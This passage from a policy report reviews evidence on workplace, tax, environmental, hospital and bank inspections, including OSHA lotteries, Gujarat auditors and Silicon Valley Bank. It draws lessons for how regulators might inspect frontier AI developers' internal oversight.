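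The study was weaker than a true experiment, and reviewers at the US Department of Labor rated its causal evidence as moderate. They noted that the researchers did not know the full list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn its names and had to build a comparison group from uninspected firms. Some of those firms may have been randomly picked but not visited, because inspectors had some discretion. The two groups did have similar injury levels and trends before the inspections, which gave the reviewers confidence that inspections caused at least part of the difference.

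Levine also noted that the study covered only one agency and one kind of inspection, and that it could not measure how the threat of inspection affected firms that were never inspected. The firms in the study were small, with an average of 34 employees, while a frontier developer may have more than a thousand.

Whether the inspections improved internal oversight depends on why injuries fell, which the injury figures cannot show. Mendeloff and Gray (2005) discuss a theory in which an inspector who finds serious problems surprises managers, and a fine holds their attention. The theory assumes that managers then take more care over safety in general, including hazards that no rule covers. If that happened in California, the inspections improved firms' internal oversight. But injuries could also have fallen because somebody put a guard on one machine, or because the inspector passed on useful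 information.

### The federal lottery

OSHA itself randomized inspections on a much larger scale. Each year it surveyed between 60,000 and 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries, then put the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary list. If a local office lacked the staff to inspect every workplace on its primary list, it entered the number it could inspect, and software picked that many at random. An office that finished its primary list did the same with its secondary list.

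Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each inspection led on average to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. According to their online appendix, inspectors arrived unannounced at workplaces that did not know they were on the inspection list. They walked through the site looking for hazards, then held a closing meeting with managers. There they discussed any violations and, typically, the strengths and weaknesses of the employer's safety system, which is roughly what an inspector of an AI developer's safety process would do. Violations led to a citation and usually a fine a few weeks later.

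The researchers' pre-specified analysis showed a smaller effect. Arnold Ventures, which supported the work, reports that being randomly selected for inspection reduced injuries involving days away from work by 3% over the inspection year and the next three years. Inspectors reached only about 80% of the selected workplaces. For those they inspected, the estimated reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07), and Arnold Ventures describes it as highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence.

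Part of the gap between 4% and 9% probably arises because OSHA later inspected some of the comparison group. It drew up new lists every year, so a workplace passed over for one list could be picked for the next. By the end of the fourth calendar year after a list came out, OSHA had inspected 78% of the workplaces the software had picked and 28% of those it had passed over under the programme. The 4% estimate doesn't adjust for this. Inspections of the comparison group make the effect look smaller than it is, especially in the later years, when researchers want to know whether it has lasted. A five-year total like the 9% also can't distinguish a steady effect from a large early one that faded.

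Li and Singleton (2019), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, studied the same programme by comparing workplaces with injury rates just above OSHA's cutoff, which were more likely to be inspected, with nearly identical ones just below it. They found that inspections reduced injuries that led to days off, restricted work or a job transfer, but only in the calendar year immediately after the inspection cycle.

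That is hard to reconcile with the five years of benefit found in California. The cutoff method estimates effects for workplaces near the cutoff, and those estimates may not hold for the most dangerous ones. The estimates also tend to be imprecise, so the study could have missed a small remaining effect. Still, anyone who cites the California result as proof of lasting effects should cite this one too.

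The federal programme removed workplaces from its inspection lists if they had already received a full inspection in the previous two years, or three years from 2009 onwards. A recently inspected workplace therefore had little reason to fear another random inspection soon, although a complaint or an accident could still prompt a visit. Injuries appear to have fallen anyway, so fear of a quick return is unlikely to be the only reason inspections work.

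Johnson and colleagues also examined whether OSHA, which had selected workplaces by their past injury rates, could have chosen better ones to inspect. They used machine learning to predict which workplaces would improve most after an inspection, and estimated that inspecting those could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections. Inspecting the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, published in The Regulatory Review, they estimated the gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers and nearly $1 billion in social benefits over the decade.

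This is a reason not to choose every inspection at random, but without random inspections the researchers could not have estimated so reliably how different kinds of workplace respond. An authority that always chooses inspections by its own judgement eventually loses the means to check that judgement. OSHA compromised by choosing at random among workplaces it already considered dangerous, which kept some of the advantages of both methods.

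### More inspections in Gujarat

More inspections do not always achieve much. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, to double the inspection rate at one group of industrial plants, with the extra visits assigned at random. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that these plants were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution standards. But the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, and the plants' compliance rose only slightly.

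The researchers attribute this to the extra visits going to the wrong plants. When inspectors chose which plants to visit, they concentrated on a few. Half of all plants got fewer than one visit a year, while Duflo and colleagues estimate that those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Random visits were less likely to reach those plants. The regulator also reserved its costly measures largely for extreme polluters, so an ordinary violation cost a plant little even after an inspector recorded it. According to Duflo and colleagues, the average inspection in the group with extra visits cost a plant about half as much as the average inspection in the comparison group.

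Using a statistical model based on the experiment, the researchers estimate that inspections the regulator chooses reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Even so, the regulator had poor knowledge of how much each plant polluted, and the researchers conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions. A separate experiment in Gujarat changed how plants' private auditors were chosen and paid, so it belongs with the evidence on auditors.

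Random inspections may have worked better in the United States than in Gujarat because they targeted dangerous workplaces and because American inspectors must fine employers for any violation they class as serious. California chose workplaces at random from dangerous industries, and OSHA chose from those with several times the normal injury rate, so inspectors could expect to find something worth correcting at most of them. This comparison is only suggestive, because the countries, industries and outcomes differ in many other ways. But a regulator that doubled its visits to AI developers, without a clear standard or a penalty that mattered to them, might well produce twice as many findings and little change in behaviour, as in Gujarat.

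### What a second visit adds

If an inspection works mainly by pointing out problems, the first one should have the largest effect. Ko, Mendeloff and Gray (2010), in *The role of inspection sequence in compliance*, examined 549,398 OSHA inspections of manufacturing plants between 1972 and 2006. The number of violations that inspectors cited fell by 28% to 48% from a plant's first inspection to its second, then declined much more slowly. The number rose with each year since the previous inspection, but only by about 15% over five years.

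A plant with ten violations at its first inspection would have five to seven at its second, and five years without a visit would add about one violation. The researchers concluded that OSHA should probably favour first inspections over repeat visits, and wait longer than the two years it then required between planned inspections.

Inspectors do not see every violation, so a lower count at the second visit could mean that the plant had improved or that the inspector had looked elsewhere. Mendeloff and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which a panel of inspectors estimated how often they would have noticed a violation if they had visited the day before an accident. Their estimate was more than 80% of the time for missing machine guards, but between 20% and 50% for most other violations. OSHA also tended to return to plants that had done badly the first time, and some of those would have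 done better the next time by chance.

Mendeloff and colleagues therefore followed individual violations. They started with 23,499 inspections from 1992 to 2002 that found a serious violation of one of 91 common standards at a manufacturing plant, and checked for ten years whether inspectors cited the same standard there again. Officially, only 1.5% of violations between 1992 and 2012 were repeats, and about 1 in 250 were failures to fix the original problem. But a violation counted as a repeat only if inspectors cited the same standard within three years, or within five from 2008 onward, and an inspector with the right training had to return to the plant to find it. When they matched health standards with later health inspections, and safety standards with later safety inspections, they found considerably higher rates of relapse for some standards.

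They also found more relapses for standards that were more hazardous to break or had brought higher initial fines, whereas a simple theory of deterrence predicts fewer relapses where fines are higher. The researchers suggest that inspectors pay more attention to these standards and so catch more violations of them. An AI authority could similarly misinterpret a lack of repeat findings. If a specialist in model security reported a weakness and a generalist made the next visit, the lack of a second finding would be weak evidence that the developer had kept the correction in place.

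Repeat visits may also matter more in some industries than in others. Mendeloff and colleagues describe research by Weil, who found a sharp drop after the first inspection in custom woodworking but much smaller effects in construction, possibly because a woodworking shop keeps the same machines from year to year, while a builder starts each project on a new site with different hazards. Frontier developers may be more like builders, since they often change their models and tools.

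### What random tax audits show over time

Effects over time are easiest to see in tax, because people file returns every year whether or not anyone audits them. Advani and colleagues studied more than 53,000 British returns that HMRC had selected at random for audit over 11 tax years, and compared those taxpayers with others it could have selected. HMRC told people it was auditing them but not that it had chosen them at random. In 36% of completed audits, HMRC found that the person had paid too little.

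In later years, audited people reported more tax than the comparison group. The difference peaked two years after the audited year, plausibly because many audits began only after people had filed the next return. It remained statistically significant for five years and was close to zero by the eighth. Over the first five years it totalled about £1,230 a person, 1.5 times what the audits themselves recovered. In the version published in 2023, Advani and colleagues attribute 60% to 65% of the revenue from audits to changes in later reporting.

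The effect faded much faster for some kinds of income than for others. For income from self-employment and dividends, it had nearly disappeared three years after its peak, while for pensions about 80% of it remained after six years. The individual estimates are noisy, but in eight of ten comparisons among people with two kinds of income, reports of the less stable income also fell back faster.

The researchers used this to work out why audits had an effect. If audits had made people expect higher penalties, the effect should have been permanent. If people had concluded that HMRC was more likely to catch them, the effect should have faded equally fast for every kind of income. Neither happened. The researchers concluded that audits work by giving HMRC information about what someone really earned in one year. Pensions barely change, so a false figure would stand out years later, but a self-employed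 person can plausibly claim to have had a bad year. People whose returns proved correct did not change their reporting afterwards, which fits this explanation because HMRC had learned nothing new about them.

If the same mechanism applied to AI developers, an inspector's knowledge would prevent backsliding mainly in things that change slowly. Once a regulator had recorded who could stop a release, the company could not easily remove that person's authority unnoticed. A record of the tests on one model would be of little use after the next release. An inspection that found nothing wrong would also change little. Beer and colleagues mention earlier research in which audits that detected no underpayment reduced later compliance.

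An audit's effect can also depend on how the authority carries it out. Beer and colleagues compared self-employed Americans whose 2014 returns were audited, about 3,000 face to face and almost 14,000 by post, with 360,000 similar taxpayers who were not audited. When a face-to-face audit began before the person filed their next return, reported tax rose by an average of 42% over the following two years. After postal audits with the same timing, it fell by 3% in the first year and 6% in the second. Postal audits that started later raised reported tax by 26%, and the researchers can't yet explain the difference. Most of these audits were not random, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

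A face-to-face audit costs the US tax authority an average of $6,418, against $564 for a postal one, so it has a strong incentive to audit by post. But in a survey of people who had been audited, most of those audited by post said they had never had an audit. An AI regulator could save money in a similar way by asking developers for documents instead of sending inspectors. A company's compliance team probably wouldn't overlook such a request, but its directors might never hear of it.

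### Announced and unannounced visits

Firms can also behave well only while they are being watched. Under the federal Clean Air Act, many American air-quality monitors run on a predictable schedule of one day in six. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data and found that the air was significantly dirtier on the other five days. The gap was larger during periods of high pollution when a city was most at risk of breaking the rules. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions.

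The gap was widest in parts of California, Montana, southern Texas and the Midwest, according to a summary from the American Economic Association. The areas with the widest gaps tended to have wood-product manufacturing and mining. The gap could arise without anyone falsifying a reading, because monitors that were accurate on the days they ran could still give a misleading picture of the whole week.

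Organizations that monitor themselves may switch off their monitors at strategic times. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American pollution monitors for signs of such shutdowns and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. A regulator that relied on an AI developer's own logs would need to check the missing periods as carefully as the entries.

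Hospital surveys show that surprise does not entirely solve the problem of staff behaving differently during inspections. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) studied deaths among patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people, around the time of unannounced accreditation surveys, in which an accrediting organisation visits a hospital, usually for several days. Patients admitted during a survey week were slightly less likely to die within 30 days than those admitted in the three weeks before or after. The hospitals did not know the date in advance, so the likeliest explanation is that staff changed how they worked once the surveyors arrived and then went back to normal. The small drop in deaths is worth having, but surveyors who took what they saw as typical would have slightly overestimated the hospital's usual quality of care.

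Surprise inspections remain useful because firms can't prepare for them. OSHA makes most of its visits without warning, and anyone who tips off an employer risks a fine of up to $1,000, six months in jail or both, according to Roofing Contractor's *OSHA on the Roof*. But when inspectors arrive unannounced, the right people may be away and the documents may be hard to find.

Whether inspectors should give an AI developer notice would depend on what they wanted to examine. If they were reviewing a release decision from six months earlier, a few weeks' notice would give the company time to bring together the people who made the decision, and it would do little harm if the company couldn't alter the test records. KPMG's staff could rework their audit papers because they had both advance notice and control of the files. Inspectors would learn much more by arriving unannounced if they wanted to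 know whether staff respond to security alerts at night, or whether engineers run internal models with more permissions than the policy allows.

### How quickly an effect might fade

A simple model shows why the rate of fading matters so much to an authority deciding how often to visit. If an inspection improves a firm's oversight and that improvement halves every 12 months, the share left after *t* years is 2^(−*t*). If the next inspection comes after *T* years and restores the full improvement, the average share in place between visits is (1 − 2^(−*T*)) / (*T* × ln 2), where ln 2 is about 0.69. That gives 72% with yearly visits, 54% with a visit every two years and 42% with one every three.

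The 12-month figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how fast improvements in internal oversight fade. The same formula gives quite different answers for other rates of fading.

| Time for half the effect to fade | Average retained, yearly visits | Visits every two years | Visits every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 54% | 34% | 24% |
| 12 months | 72% | 54% | 42% |
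| 3 years | 89% | 80% | 72% |

Moving from three-yearly to yearly visits triples the number of inspections. If half of an inspection's effect fades in 12 months, the change raises the average effect between visits from 42% to 72% of its initial level. If half the effect takes three years to fade, the average rises only from 72% to 89%, and the inspectors' time might do more good elsewhere.

British tax audits support gradual fading, although the effect took two years to peak. For self-employment income, the estimated effect was close to zero three years after the peak, when an effect that halved every 12 months would be down to an eighth. For pensions, 80% of the effect remained after six years, which implies a half-life of almost 19 years. Li and Singleton found no effect after the first year, which suggests fast decay. In air monitoring and hospital surveys, improvements lasted only days,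 though these look more like performances for an observer than real changes that wore off.

In the California study, by contrast, the benefits persisted for at least five years. Ko and colleagues found some fading, but so little that it would be hard to justify yearly inspections on that ground. The Gujarat experiment provides almost no evidence on how long effects last because its effect was so small.

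The model also assumes that each new visit restores everything the firm has lost. That may overstate the effect of repeat visits if firms get used to inspections, or understate it if a second visit turns a temporary fix into a habit. The effect may also not fade smoothly. Internal auditors who start comparing tested and released models after an inspection may do it perfectly for a year, then stop altogether when the team reorganises or when a new way of packaging models makes their checklist useless. The check would have to last through three or four major releases a year, so researchers would need to track it from release to release as well as from year to year.

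## How inspection findings reach boards and managers

Inspectors give the firm a list of findings, and the firm mostly decides how to respond. A manager drafts the reply, someone summarises it for the directors, and months later an auditor may check whether the correction works. Studies of banks and hospitals offer some evidence on how effective this process is, but most measured loans or patient care and did not examine boards.

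### From a draft to a closed finding

The developer in the earlier example ran its cyberattack test on one version of a model and released another. If a regulator handled the case roughly as bank examiners would, the finding would pass through six steps.

| Step | What happens | Where it can stall |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Inspectors write down the mismatch and the requirement it breaks, and colleagues and lawyers review the text | Reviewers keep asking for more evidence, or soften the wording until the problem is unclear |
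| Management's reply | Managers correct factual errors, then accept or dispute the finding | They agree to retest this model and promise nothing about the next one |
| Report to the board | Directors receive the finding and the reply | It reaches them as one line among dozens |
| Owner and deadline | The company makes one executive responsible and sets a date | The executive does not control the team that has to change, and the date slips |
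| Verification | Internal audit or the inspectors test the correction | They confirm that a new procedure exists without checking that staff follow it |
| Closure | The regulator records the problem as solved | It does so before the company has gone through another release |

Outsiders can't easily tell where a finding has stalled, because the regulator's records list it as open whether or not anybody is working on it. Directors may not know either. If the chief executive's staff summarise the findings for the board, directors learn about a problem from the people responsible for it. A regulator can reduce the board's reliance on those staff by addressing its letter to the board and presenting the findings in person.

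Findings about oversight itself are the most awkward to resolve. Internal audit normally verifies that managers have fixed a problem, but it can't credibly verify fixes to its own work, so the inspectors have to return to check them. And when inspectors find that a board is ineffective, they depend on that same board to fix the problem.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank for technology start-ups, had both of those findings open when it failed on 10 March 2023. The bank relied heavily on uninsured deposits from a narrow group of customers, and its investments had lost value as interest rates rose. In the cover letter to its review that April, the Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure a textbook case of mismanagement. It blamed the directors for not holding senior leaders to account, and its own supervisors for not acting forcefully enough.

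According to the review, the Federal Reserve issued 54 findings to the bank and its parent company from 2019 onwards, and 31 were still open at the end. Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) notes that this was three times the average at similar banks. Spending ten minutes on each open finding would have taken directors more than five hours. The oldest dated from June 2019 and concerned the second line of defence for technology, the staff who should challenge the people running the systems. Twelve were in the more urgent category, which calls for immediate attention.

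On 31 May 2022 examiners told the bank that its board had not ensured that senior managers handled risk in a way that suited the bank's size and complexity. They also found material weaknesses in the risk management programme and in internal audit, which had not properly covered the bank's independent risk staff. After another examination that autumn, they judged that internal audit was not fully effective, partly because of how the auditors assessed risks and decided what to audit. These findings were accurate and much like those an inspector of an AI developer's safety process would hope to write, but the bank still failed nine months after the first of them.

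The directors received a satisfactory rating for the bank's management every year from 2017 to 2021. When the parent company passed $100 billion in assets in February 2021, it moved into a stricter programme with a new supervisory team. By that autumn the team was considering rating governance and controls as deficient. But it decided it lacked the support for a downgrade only months after its predecessors had given a satisfactory rating, and waited for the governance examination. The board heard the new ratings in July 2022, and the formal letter followed in August.

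A deficient rating normally leads to a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action in which a bank agrees to make specified changes. Supervisors started drafting one after the August letter. Several offices and the Californian regulator had to review it, and some reviewers wondered whether to wait for the results of further examinations. On 1 December 2022, the team told senior Federal Reserve staff that the bank's clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year, or 12.5% of their balances. The memorandum was still a draft when the bank failed, almost seven months after the letter.

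The reviewers attribute the delay partly to supervisory culture. Staff told them that it had changed from about 2018, and that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising one. No formal policy required this. In 2021 staff warned the bank to expect a memorandum about its information technology, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. Limited resources and timing also contributed to the delay. Between 2016 and 2022 the Federal Reserve's supervisory workforce shrank by 3% while the banking sector's assets grew by 37%, and the agency cancelled some examinations during the pandemic. Nobody had planned the bank's move to the stricter programme, so the new team was still hiring after it took over.

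Most of these problems could recur with AI. Frontier developers also grow quickly, and a regulator that sizes its team for the company as it was a year ago will act late. At the release rate that Gomez and colleagues cite, a developer would release two or three major models in the time the finding about Silicon Valley Bank's board stayed open. A regulator could set itself a deadline for escalation, such as issuing a formal order if a finding about the board is still open after two releases. That would leave less room for delay, though staff could become hesitant to write the finding at all.

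### Unannounced inspections of Italian banks

Silicon Valley Bank is not a representative case, because officials publish long reviews of banks that fail but seldom of banks that fix a problem. *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2019) covers the more ordinary case of the Bank of Italy's on-site inspections of small mutual banks between 2010 and 2017.

Each year the central bank excludes the banks that pass its initial screening and uses a confidential algorithm to rank the rest. The number it inspects depends on how many inspectors are available in each part of the country. On average, inspectors visited 77 eligible banks a year and did not visit 66, and the researchers compared the two groups. The banks didn't know that they were on the list or when inspectors would arrive. A typical team had three inspectors from Rome and two from the local office,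 and the leader could not come from the local office. Inspectors could read credit files and the bank's correspondence with its borrowers, which banks do not have to submit in their regular reports.

Inspected banks then admitted to more bad loans, with the reported amount rising by about 3.6% relative to the other group in the first quarter after the inspection. The researchers also give a figure of 12%, but that adds up the difference over four quarters, which seems to count the same loans more than once. Total lending fell by 2% to 3% and recovered after about seven quarters. The banks cut credit to the weak borrowers whose loans they had just reclassified and lent more to healthy firms.

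The researchers also found that, one year after an inspection, banks had fewer elected members (a category that includes directors and the chief executive) and more members of internal supervisory bodies. They found no clear change in the number of other managers. They conclude that inspections led banks to replace directors and strengthen internal control, and that this helps explain the better lending. They cite American research by Granja and Leuz, who found more turnover on bank boards under stricter regulators.

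The governance result is much weaker than the lending result. The estimated changes are −0.030 for elected members and +0.020 for supervisory members. If these are numbers of people, as the researchers' description implies, they amount to one fewer elected member for every 33 inspected banks and one more supervisory member for every 50. If the researchers used logarithms, as they did for loans, the changes are a decrease of about 3% and an increase of about 2%. The supervisory category also includes liquidators, who wind up failing banks, so part of the increase may be unrelated to closer monitoring.

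The way the Bank of Italy selected banks for inspection may also have affected the result. Its algorithm takes a bank's organisational structure into account, and the researchers tested whether the ranking predicted a bank's financial health, but not whether it predicted changes on the board. Some inspected banks might have changed their directors without an inspection. The abstract of the later version by Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues (2021) still reports the results on lending but does not mention governance.

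Even a large effect would show only that some members left and others joined. Nobody observed whether the new supervisory members asked better questions, or whether the remaining directors listened to them. The Italian inspectors also had an unusually exact remedy, because they could make a bank reclassify a particular loan, and the correction appeared in its accounts within months. An inspector who told an AI developer to improve its release decisions would wait longer for the result and find it harder to recognise.

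### More supervisory attention in the United States

American evidence comes from banks that received more supervision than others of similar size. Supervisors spend extra time on troubled banks, which biases simple comparisons in the same way as inspecting workplaces after accidents. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, avoided this bias by using differences between the Federal Reserve's 12 districts. The largest banks in each district get the most attention, and a bank of a given size can be among the top five in one district but rank much lower in another. A top-five bank receives 15% to 50% more supervisory hours than a similar-sized bank outside the top five, according to the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics (2016).

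Hirtle and colleagues found that banks that received more attention from supervisors held less risky loans and suffered less in industry downturns, without growing more slowly or earning less. The data on supervisors' hours run from 2006 to 2014, but the comparison of outcomes goes back to 1991, according to slides from the New York Fed. The researchers looked at finances, supervisory ratings and enforcement actions, but did not measure what boards did. A safer loan book might be due to a persistent director, or to a lending manager who wanted to avoid further disputes with examiners.

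The benefit also depended on the economy. Byambaa, Hirtle and Kovner (2020) report that the two groups of banks differed mainly in recessions, and recommend judging supervision over a whole economic cycle. An evaluator who looked at an AI inspection regime after two uneventful years could easily conclude, wrongly, that it did nothing. Evaluators can also overrate supervision. The Federal Reserve's head office rated the San Francisco supervisors responsible for Silicon Valley Bank as "Strong" or "Effective" every year from 2019 to 2022. Some of the head office staff who assessed that work had also taken part in it, a conflict of interest that an internal auditor would be expected to avoid.

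### Hospital inspections

Hospital inspectors, like inspectors of an AI developer, have to judge how well staff carry out a risky process when most lapses cause no visible harm. In 2015 the Norwegian Board of Health Supervision began a four-year research project on its own inspections of sepsis care in emergency departments. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that needs quick treatment. *Early diagnosis of sepsis in emergency departments, time to treatment* covers the first part of the project, in which researchers used patient records from 24 hospitals to measure how well staff followed the guidelines before the inspections.

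Husabø, Hovlid and colleagues then studied the effect with a stepped-wedge design, in which inspectors visit every hospital in random order and researchers compare hospitals already inspected with those still waiting. The results, published in 2020, covered more than 7,000 patients. After the inspections, the odds of receiving antibiotics within an hour roughly doubled, and doctors saw more patients within the time set at triage. Deaths and the length of hospital stays also fell, but those reductions were no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the general trend over time.

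This is encouraging for process inspections. The inspectors had a few precise standards and could check them against time-stamped records, although better record-keeping may explain part of the improvement. The follow-up also included more reviews of patient records over roughly a year, and staff knew that someone would look again, so the study can't show that the improvement would have lasted without further checks. It measured what doctors and nurses did, not what hospital boards did. The research group held focus groups about leadership at inspected hospitals, which may help explain how managers became involved but can't measure how much their oversight changed.

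English hospitals showed less benefit. In 2013, the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care in England, introduced a tougher regime in which large teams inspected whole hospitals and published ratings. Castro-Avila, Bloor and Thompson (2019) used an interrupted time series to examine whether the trends in falls and pressure ulcers changed after inspections. Both were already becoming less common, and they found no sign that inspections sped up the decline. Inspectors also looked at many other things, so the study could have missed improvements elsewhere. Still, a hospital may find it harder to act on dozens of comments about everything from staffing to leadership than on an exact count of patients who waited too long for antibiotics.

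In *Impact of the Care Quality Commission on provider performance* (2018), Smithson and colleagues studied the commission's influence more broadly. They too found only small and mixed effects on the performance figures they could measure. From interviews and case studies, they distinguished eight ways a regulator can influence an organisation. The right-hand column below applies each to an imaginary AI developer.

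| Kind of influence | How it works | Possible example at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory | Managers work towards the standards before anyone visits | Staff put their release records in order |
| Directive | Managers do what inspectors tell them | The company retests the released version |
| Organisational | Managers reflect on how the organisation works and go beyond the finding | The board asks whether other safety tests have the same gap |
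| Relational | Inspectors persuade through informal contact | An internal auditor asks an inspector about a doubtful method |
| Informational | Other people use what the regulator publishes | Customers compare inspection reports |
| Stakeholder | The regulator prompts other bodies to press for change | An insurer demands a correction |
| Lateral | Organisations learn from one another | Two developers compare how they track model versions |
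| Systemic | The regulator combines findings to identify wider problems | The regulator reports that most developers have the same gap |

Lasting improvement in internal oversight would mostly have to come from organisational influence, which a regulator can't simply order. Regulators can order changes to a board's membership, as the Federal Reserve did when it made Wells Fargo replace four of its 16 directors after a fraud scandal, but it is harder to get the remaining directors to ask tougher questions. Smithson and colleagues thought the commission should rely less on large, infrequent inspections and more on regular informal contact. That might help managers think beyond the list of findings, but it would also bring inspectors closer to the people they inspect, which risks regulatory capture.

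### Committees and paperwork

A firm can satisfy inspectors with committees, policies and minutes without changing how it works, which scholars call symbolic compliance. In health care, the clearest hint of this comes from a South African trial of 20 public hospitals. It was one of only two studies that Flodgren and colleagues included in the 2016 update of their review of external inspection for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Hospitals that went through an accreditation programme roughly doubled their compliance with its standards, while the others hardly changed. But among the separate measures of quality, only nurses' own opinion of care clearly improved. These results are consistent with hospitals having learned mainly to pass the assessment, though the trial may also have been too small or too short to detect better treatment.

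The other study Flodgren and colleagues included was about hospital infections in England. Infection rates were already falling when the inspections began, and the reviewers could draw no firm conclusion.

Inspectors can also focus too much on paperwork. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) after Silicon Valley Bank failed argued that bank examination had become like management consulting, and that examiners should focus on core financial risks. The bank's open findings partly support this. At least 13 of the 31 concerned technology, data or information security, while six concerned liquidity, the bank's ability to pay depositors who wanted their money back. Only one dealt directly with how the bank modelled interest rate risk, and examiners opened it less than four months before the bank failed. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review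 of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommends guidance that would make supervisors of large banks assess financial indicators as well as forward-looking risks.

The examiners also found that the board did not oversee its managers, which the Federal Reserve counts among the causes of the bank's failure. If they had written only about interest rates, the bank might have adjusted its model and kept the same passive directors. The bank would have found it harder to put off the criticism of its board if the examiners had connected it to the interest-rate findings by naming the losses the directors had failed to ask about. An AI inspector could do the same by naming, in each finding about a safety committee, the release decision that the committee should have questioned.

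Whether a committee does real work also depends on what happens outside the firm. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel studied American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency offered lower penalties to companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations. A company that used the scheme was in effect promising to police itself, and the researchers checked whether sites that made this promise went on to comply better.

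Some companies kept the promise. They were more likely to do so if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with a poor record were less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement. Because companies chose whether to join the scheme, the study is weaker evidence of cause and effect than an experiment would be.

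The paperwork objection is therefore right about firms that nobody watches, but too pessimistic about the rest. If the results carry over to AI, regular inspection of all the main developers would make their safety committees more likely to do their job. A committee that a company sets up to escape a penalty would also deserve extra suspicion. The finding about poor records is the most troubling for a regulator, because the developers with the weakest internal oversight would also be the least likely to keep a promise to improve it.

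### Which changes on boards anyone has seen

Only the Italian researchers counted changes in a firm's governing bodies after nearly random inspections, comparing the year before the visit with the year after. Whether the new members stayed for a second or third year is unknown. Granja and Leuz provide some support from the United States, also on board membership. At Silicon Valley Bank, the examiners' finding about the board was still open when the bank failed.

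The claim that directors became better at overseeing risk is inferred from safer loans in Italy and the United States. The inference is reasonable because boards approve lending policy and appoint the people who carry it out, but better front-line conduct is poor evidence of better board oversight. Norwegian emergency departments treated sepsis faster after inspections, but no one established that a hospital board had done anything differently. A regulator that wants to know whether an AI developer's directors have become better at overseeing risk will have to examine what the directors themselves do.

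## How inspection changes internal auditors and external reviewers

Directors who want an independent opinion on how managers handle a risk usually turn to an auditor. But the firm generally chooses and pays its outside auditor, who may lose the client by writing an unwelcome report. Internal auditors have a similar problem, since their salaries and promotions come from the firm they criticise. A regulator can try to correct this by inspecting the auditors' work as well as the firm's.

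Suppose an audit firm earns $100,000 a year in profit from a client and thinks an honest report has an even chance of losing that client. Honesty then costs the firm $50,000 in expected profit. If an inspector re-checks one audit in five and always recognises a false one, the penalty for a false report must exceed $250,000 to make honesty more profitable. The regulator can raise the penalty or re-check more often. It can also stop the client from choosing its auditor, and then a much smaller penalty might be enough. American inspectors of audit firms mostly rely on re-checking and penalties, while an experiment in India also changed who chose the auditor.

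### The auditor experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, industrial plants in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

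The system worked badly in practice, as Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the readings. The regulator thought the reports were useless and hardly looked at them. Industry sued to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator ignored them, but lost.

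The researchers worked with the regulator to randomly assign 233 of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to a new system for 2009 and 2010, leaving the rest under the old one. Under the new system, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

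Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, which the plants' auditors did not expect. Those auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' figures were between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant would pass without attracting attention. The colleges also found more very clean chimneys than the auditors had, perhaps because it was cheaper to invent a figure just under the limit than to measure a low one properly.

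Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the particle readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings at the same group of plants. Among audit firms that worked under both systems at once, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the result.

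Plants under the new system also polluted less, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audit visits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group increased the estimate, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11.

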